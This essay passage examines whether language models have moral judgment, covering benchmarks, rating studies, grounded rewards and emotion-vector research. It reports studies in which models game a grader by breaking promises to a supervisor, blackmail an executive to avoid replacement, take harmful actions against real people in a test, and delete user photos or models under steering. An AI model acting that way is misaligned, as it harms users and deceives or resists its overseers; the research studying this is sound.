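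Zhu and Lazar had models write the checklists, as the philosophers had done. On 100 dilemmas, the checklists from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro included 84 to 89 percent of the philosophers' points. The models also added many points that the philosophers had left out, though a large share of these concerned how to frame the dilemma or what practical steps to take. GPT-5.4 then judged that 44 percent of the criteria broke the benchmark's own rule against being too specific. After the models rewrote these criteria, the average score for answering the dilemmas rose from 71 to 89.

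These results make it hard to argue that models lack knowledge of moral considerations. They are weaker evidence of good judgment, because very small models did almost as well as large ones. Llama 3.2 3B's checklists captured 81 percent of the philosophers' points. On the rewritten criteria, Gemma 3 4B scored 89 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90. A test on which such different models get nearly the same score probably measures something easy. The checklist task also rewards listing everything that could matter, whereas a doctor at the bedside has to pick out the two or three considerations that matter most. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that a model could write good checklists and still fail in messier settings, and that their results don't settle whether it makes its judgments for the right reasons.

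A study by Sarah Hubbard, David Kidd and Andrei Stupu suggests that a model's choices can fail to reflect what it knows. They asked four older models to choose between options that served different serious values, such as a programme for worker safety and one for environmental protection. According to Harvard's *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?*, the models rated these choices as very difficult but chose the same way almost every time. Kidd compares them to a politician who pretends to agonise over a decision.

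That comparison is a little unfair, because a doctor may find a decision agonising and still make the same choice every time if the reasons on one side are slightly stronger. But the models always put human safety first, whether the alternative was the environment, education or employment. A simple rule would explain that pattern as well as careful weighing would, and a model following such a rule would have nothing to find difficult. The models' claims that the choices were difficult are therefore poor evidence that they weighed the options.

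### Do good ratings show good judgment?

If reasons are hard to test, researchers can instead ask people to rate the advice, and models do well by this standard. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. According to The Decoder, they rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

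The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to treating such raters as the authority. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, he points out that someone who reads quickly may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah reached after long thought. If the columnist's advice is unwelcome and the model's is more soothing, raters could give the better advice the lower rating.

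Another objection is that raters respond to how the advice is written, so a fluent, well-organised paragraph may seem wiser than a hurried one that makes the same point. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025) makes this argument about an earlier study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, in which people rated GPT-4's moral explanations as more virtuous, trustworthy and intelligent than those of university students. The raters could also tell which explanations came from the model, so the two kinds of text must have differed noticeably.

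Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tried to remove the difference in style by showing GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example. They then had it answer 20 of his readers' dilemmas, all published after GPT-4's release. The raters were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students and a panel of academics and clergy. None of them knew which replies were Appiah's and which were GPT-4's.

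When the styles were more alike, raters found the two sources about equally useful. When they had to choose, they preferred GPT-4's advice 57 percent of the time. Only the people recruited online showed a clear preference, choosing GPT-4 60 percent of the time. The experts chose it 56 percent of the time and the students 51 percent, and chance could explain both figures. Style may therefore explain some of GPT-4's success, but it doesn't seem to explain all of it. One sample reply can't make two writers sound identical, and Meincke and colleagues accept that their raters still judged the advice and its delivery together. GPT-4's advantage was also smaller here than the advantage in Dillion's study, which could be because GPT-4 is the older model.

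People judge moral writing partly by who they think wrote it. In a further experiment with 642 people, participants chose the model's advice 54 percent of the time when they did not know its source and 47 percent when they did. *A moral Turing test* also found that people agreed more with moral justifications they believed a human had written, regardless of who actually wrote them.

Even with a perfect control for style, these ratings would show only how raters judged the advice on paper, since nobody checked how things turned out for readers who followed it. Raters also can't tell when a reader's letter leaves out a relevant fact that an experienced adviser might have asked about.

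### From judgment to conduct

Giving good advice is also different from acting on it. In a July 2026 test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken harmful actions against real people outside the test, though no real-world harm resulted. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated replays, the model often took such actions even where it said, when asked directly, that they would harm real people. The paper reports similar results for other companies' models.

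Snoswell and colleagues argue more generally that models' moral understanding far exceeds their moral behaviour. They find this unsurprising because a language model is not an integrated individual. A model gets one prompt when it is asked whether an action is wrong, and a different prompt when it is given a task in which that action would be useful. If moving instructions within a prompt can change a verdict, switching from answering questions to carrying out a task could plausibly change much more.

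People also act against their stated moral judgments, as the meat-eating ethicists and the experiments with real shocks suggest. But the causes are usually familiar, such as appetite, fear or exhaustion, so colleagues can allow for them. They know that a surgeon at the end of a night shift may cut corners she would condemn when rested. Nobody yet has comparable knowledge of when a model will act against its stated verdict, so its answers to vignettes are weak evidence of what it will do with access to a hospital's records.

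### Do people's reasons pass the same tests?

People also come up with many of their reasons after reaching a verdict. In a study from 2000, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues told students about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use contraception and come to no harm. Most called it wrong and gave reasons that the story had already ruled out, such as the risk of a disabled child. Many still called it wrong after they ran out of reasons. In a 2012 study, Lars Hall and his colleagues gave 160 people a survey on moral questions and secretly reversed two of each person's answers. More than two-thirds failed to notice at least one reversal, and many then defended the opposite of their original answer.

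The judges' silence about the general's remorse suggests that practitioners have this problem too, and Wasson and colleagues note that people's moral choices, like models', can reverse with framing and order. They also cite a study in which human moral choices fit consistent rankings. However, researchers have to estimate a person's tendencies by pooling many repeated choices, and pooling is what made the models look consistent. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not give their rewritten stories to people, so their results can't show that a panel of doctors would have been more consistent.

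It would therefore be unfair to dismiss a model's judgment merely because its stated reasons may not have produced it. One remaining difference is that the reasons a person gives can affect her later decisions. Suppose the doctor lets the old man with pneumonia stay at home and says that his life is his own. Even if she made up her mind before she thought of that reason, colleagues who heard it can ask her what has changed if she overrides a similar patient's wishes next week. She may then have to revise either her principle or her practice. A reason that a model gives one user normally has no effect on what it tells the next.

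When two doctors agree about a written case, each has some idea how the other will behave on the ward, because they have similar training and have watched each other work. When a doctor and a model agree, the doctor knows much less about what the model was responding to, so she is less able to predict what it will do in an untested case, such as one where the patient is confused or the patient's daughter is lying. Models are easier to study in one respect, though, because researchers can test them on many versions of the same case, whereas a doctor would remember the earlier versions and soon lose patience.

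## Can a model be given what text leaves out?

Prompts can move a model's verdicts closer to those of practitioners, as they did when a model's answers to 44 cases were compared with doctors' answers. Researchers have also adjusted models to match a particular medic's priorities. But neither method teaches the model anything about harm, and telling GPT-4o to consider sympathy did not make it decide as the judges had. Developers could only give a model what text leaves out by changing what it learns from.

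### More accounts, expert ratings and written values

The simplest remedy is more text from people who have dealt with harm or suffered it. A model trained on interviews like those with the neonatal nurses, for example, could learn signs of infection that textbooks had left out. Such accounts could fill the first of the five roles that experience might play, supplying facts, and help with training recognition. They could also serve as evidence. An emergency doctor rarely hears from the patients she saved, but a model could learn from thousands of people with spinal injuries who say they are glad to be alive.

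Written accounts are less likely to give a model concepts in Hume's sense. Even a million more of them could still understate pain that had stopped before people wrote about it.

Companies can also pay nurses or judges to rate a model's answers. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, object that these experts rate an answer before anyone has acted on it. They argue that this usually limits how good the model can become, because the model cannot discover better strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. Ratings from the Chicago doctors of 1961 would presumably have taught a model to hide a cancer diagnosis.

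Written explanations of values add the reasons that ratings leave out. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it cares less about Claude's ethical theorizing than about Claude "knowing how to actually be ethical in a specific context". Anthropic thinks explaining its reasons makes the document more likely to cultivate good values. That is plausible, because a model that has learned why honesty matters could apply that reason to cases no rule covers.

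Reasons can prompt a judgment, but they do little to teach a model to recognize what matters in a situation. In Aristotle's example, the cook would learn from reasons that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light. Recognition has to be learned from examples, and Claude writes many of its own, using the constitution to produce sample conversations. A model that has never learned to notice that a patient looks at his daughter before every answer is unlikely to include that detail in a conversation it writes for its own training.

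### Pictures and recordings of harm

A video of the patient would show the look even if no one thought it worth mentioning. Recordings could therefore supply unwritten facts and train recognition better than text does. A model trained to predict how a recording of a sick baby continues might learn which changes in the baby's face come before a crisis, including some that nurses have never put into words. If it learned only from captions, it would mostly learn to see what the caption writers had noticed.

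People can see harm without recognising it, as happened when people born unable to feel pain watched video clips. Images may even make a model's judgment worse, as the title of *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) claims. The paper considers factors such as whether a person uses direct physical force, benefits from the outcome or intends the harm, all of which also affect people's judgments.

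A recording can also be one-sided, like the photographs that activists use. Film from an intensive care unit would show the pain of treatment but not the years at home that some patients gain from it.

### Learning from consequences

Silver and Sutton, leading researchers in reinforcement learning, propose that AI systems learn mainly from the results of their own actions. They call this the era of experience. Their example is AlphaProof, which began with about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs, then generated a hundred million more while a proof checker verified which ones worked.

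Silver and Sutton want future systems to learn over months or years and to receive "grounded" rewards, which come from what happens in the world. A health assistant's reward might depend on its user's sleep and resting heart rate. People can also provide grounded rewards. If a user takes a medicine the assistant suggested and then reports how bad their headache is, the report measures the effect of the advice, whereas an expert rating the advice can only predict it.

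Their argument has some force in ethics too. They point out that a system trained on human thinking from 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and that people overcame such ideas by testing them against the world. In the same way, a system that told cancer patients the truth and learned how they were doing a month later could have corrected the doctors who thought it best to hide the truth. Consequences could supply facts and evidence, and could train recognition wherever feedback is quick and clear.

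But somebody has to decide what counts as a good consequence. Take the dying man who must choose between relief from pain and saying goodbye to his children. Suppose his pain is 8 out of 10 if he stays awake and 0 if the doctor sedates him, and the system's reward is

reward = w × (1 if he says goodbye, 0 if he does not) − pain

Sedating him earns a reward of 0, and keeping him awake earns w − 8, where w is the value assigned to the farewell. If nobody includes the farewell, w is 0 and the system learns to sedate him. If w is 10, it learns to keep him awake. The system can discover by trial and error which drug relieves his pain, but not what w should be, because w is part of the definition of success.

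Silver and Sutton would let users shape the reward, so the man could say how much the farewell matters to him, and his feedback could correct the system later. That would respect his values, but the system would then be learning the most important thing from his words. He also gets to say goodbye only once, and cannot report afterwards that the system got it wrong. AlphaProof could fail at millions of proofs without hurting anyone, but a system that learned to care for dying patients by trial and error would have to mistreat some of them in order to learn.

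A system that receives a reward also doesn't encounter anyone's suffering. When a patient's headache rating falls from 7 to 3, the system receives a different number and adjusts. It would adjust the same way if the numbers were room temperatures. A nurse who gives a painkiller also learns that it worked, but from a person who stops groaning and asks for a drink. She may also notice that he is reporting less pain because he doesn't want to bother her.

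A system that learns from a score may come to pursue the score itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version, one on each of two sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set implied the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

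| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version kept its promise mainly when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. More reinforcement learning had made its behavior depend more on what it predicted would score well. The run trained abilities rather than care for others, and safety training might have changed the result. But the same problem could arise with grounded rewards. For example, a health assistant rewarded when patients report less pain could learn to reassure them into reporting less without relieving the pain.

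### Something that works like feeling

McGrath thinks feeling draws a person's attention to what matters morally. If so, a model might need some equivalent of feeling. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for one in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. They then found a direction, or vector, in the model's internal activity for each emotion, much as Yu and colleagues did for moral concerns.

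The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user cheerfully reported taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the message stayed just as cheerful. In another conversation, a user wanted to maximise engagement among young, low-income players who spent heavily on a game's chance-based features. The "angry" vector was active while the model listed the ways this would exploit them.

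The vectors also affected the model's behavior. In a fictional scenario, an AI assistant learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed him in 22 percent of runs. Strengthening the "desperate" vector raised this to 72 percent, and strengthening "calm" lowered it to 0. Weakening "nervous" also made blackmail more common, and the model then expressed few of the moral reservations it usually showed even when it blackmailed him. Something that works like nervousness may therefore help ethical objections keep influencing what the model does, which is close to what McGrath says feeling does for people.

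*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports similar vectors in two small open models. In both, as in Claude, the main difference among the vectors closely matched how pleasant or unpleasant people find the emotions.

None of this shows that a model feels anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues do not say that it does. The vectors probably come from text, because a model can more easily predict what a frustrated customer will write if it represents his frustration. Claude used the same vectors for the user, itself and fictional characters, and the researchers found no lasting mood. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that changing a model's behaviour by strengthening a vector does not prove that the vector is an emotion. A mere concept of anger would also affect the output, because the model uses its concepts to predict text.

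Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, look for emotion in changes like those fear causes in a person, and do not require conscious feeling. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. They see no such reorganisation in Claude, whose vectors affect what it writes as any other part of the context would. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, reviews this and two other studies and concludes that they do not distinguish pleasant or unpleasant states from preferences, value judgments or role-play.

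Research on pain raises a further doubt. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, found a direction in 25 open models that separates sentences about pain from sentences about fear, other negative emotions and painless sensations. In conversations, it responded to harm aimed at the model but not to suffering the model observed in the user. The directions for fear and negative emotion did the opposite. However, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports that the directions for one's own pain and other people's overlap heavily, and that in the last stages of a model's processing, the pain direction responds more to harm aimed at others.

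Even if this direction amounts to something like pain, strengthening it does not make a model kinder, just as suffering does not always make people kinder. When Tagliabue and colleagues strengthened it in Qwen 2.5 models, or trained the models to similar effect, the models chose to delete a user's photos, another model or themselves in 51 to 94 percent of trials, compared with at most 5 percent normally.

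Emotional language can also sway a model when it shouldn't. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added phrases such as "Feeling joy" to descriptions of everyday acts and asked seven models to rate how acceptable the acts were. Positive emotions generally raised the ratings and negative ones lowered them, by more than a point on a seven-point scale in the most affected model. In a set of paired claims, the added emotion made the unreasonable claim score higher than the reasonable one in up to 20 percent of cases. Human raters showed no systematic shifts. The larger models were swayed less, which suggests the problem may shrink as models improve.

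### Can something that never suffers understand suffering?

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that algorithms cannot be moral agents. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. Véliz thinks algorithms resemble zombies in the ways that matter for morality:

1. To understand what it means to inflict pain, one must know from experience what pain is.
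2. Algorithms feel nothing, so they lack this understanding.
3. An algorithm's "values" are at most items on a list, perhaps with numbers for how much each one weighs.
4. A being that does not feel cannot value anything, and a being that values nothing cannot act for moral reasons.

The third step accurately describes the triage software that stores a medic's priorities as numbers between 0 and 1. The first step is harder to accept as it stands. People born unable to feel pain know that burns are terrible, and nobody thinks their condition excuses them from responsibility for burning someone. Véliz could reply that they have known grief and fear, and that any kind of suffering is enough. But then the argument only separates models from people, and gives practitioners such as nurses no advantage over anyone else who has suffered.

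The usual reply is that good judgment requires only the right sensitivity. Someone has to notice that the old man with pneumonia is confused, give his confusion the right weight and act on it, and do the same in cases nobody has prepared them for. It makes no difference to the patient whether a feeling or something else produces this sensitivity. McGrath's account allows for a judge without feelings, and Goldenberg and Gross would say a machine has emotions if its processing changed in the right ways, whether or not the machine was conscious.

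This reply seems right about verdicts, but it does not address Véliz's point about responsibility. A model could judge every case well and still be unable to answer to the old man's daughter for a mistake. The humanitarian negotiators said the same about taking a model's advice.

The right sensitivity is also a demanding standard. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) found that in 14 models, the internal direction that changes moral judgments also changes non-moral evaluations. A model that relied on one general scale from bad to good could still reach sound moral judgments, because much of what is bad for people is also wrong to do to them. It might do worse when only one of these is true, as with a justified treatment that causes pain or an unjustified deception that causes none.

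### An experiment to separate the remedies

Developers have tended to combine these remedies, so when a model improves, researchers can't tell which one helped. They could separate the effects with the method Højmark and colleagues used, which was to train copies of one model on different but closely matched documents. For example, they might give each of five copies a different kind of extra training about hospital care.

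| Copy | Extra training |
|---|---|
| A | Textbooks and guidelines |
| B | Practitioners' detailed accounts of particular cases, with their verdicts removed |
| C | The same accounts with the verdicts left in |
| D | The accounts in B, plus recordings of the same cases |
| E | The accounts in B, plus rewards based on what patients and families reported months later |

The textbooks in A would have to discuss suffering about as often as the accounts do, because a model might become more cautious just from reading a lot about pain. In the o3 experiment, both copies of the earlier version broke fewer promises after the extra training, probably because all the documents discussed honesty. The starting model would also have read many nurses' memoirs already, so a cleaner experiment would train small models from scratch on text without such accounts.

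The test would present recent cases from other hospitals in three forms: a short vignette, the full untidy notes and a recording. Experienced practitioners, newcomers and all five copies could ask questions before deciding. Researchers would compare how closely each copy agreed with the experienced practitioners with how closely those practitioners agreed with one another. They would then alter one fact at a time to see whose verdicts changed.

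If C did better than A but B did not, the model would probably have learned what practitioners conclude rather than what they notice. If B did better on the notes as well as the vignettes, much of what practice teaches could be put into words. If D did better only on the recordings, that would suggest practitioners see things they do not write down. E might agree with the practitioners less than B did, which could be an improvement if the patients' later reports showed that the practitioners had been wrong.

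Researchers could test the role of anything like feeling by weakening the emotion vectors in copy B and repeating the cases. For comparison, they could weaken random directions by the same amount. If the model could still answer factual questions about medicine but no longer recognized the old man's confusion, its judgment would depend on those vectors, whether or not it felt anything.
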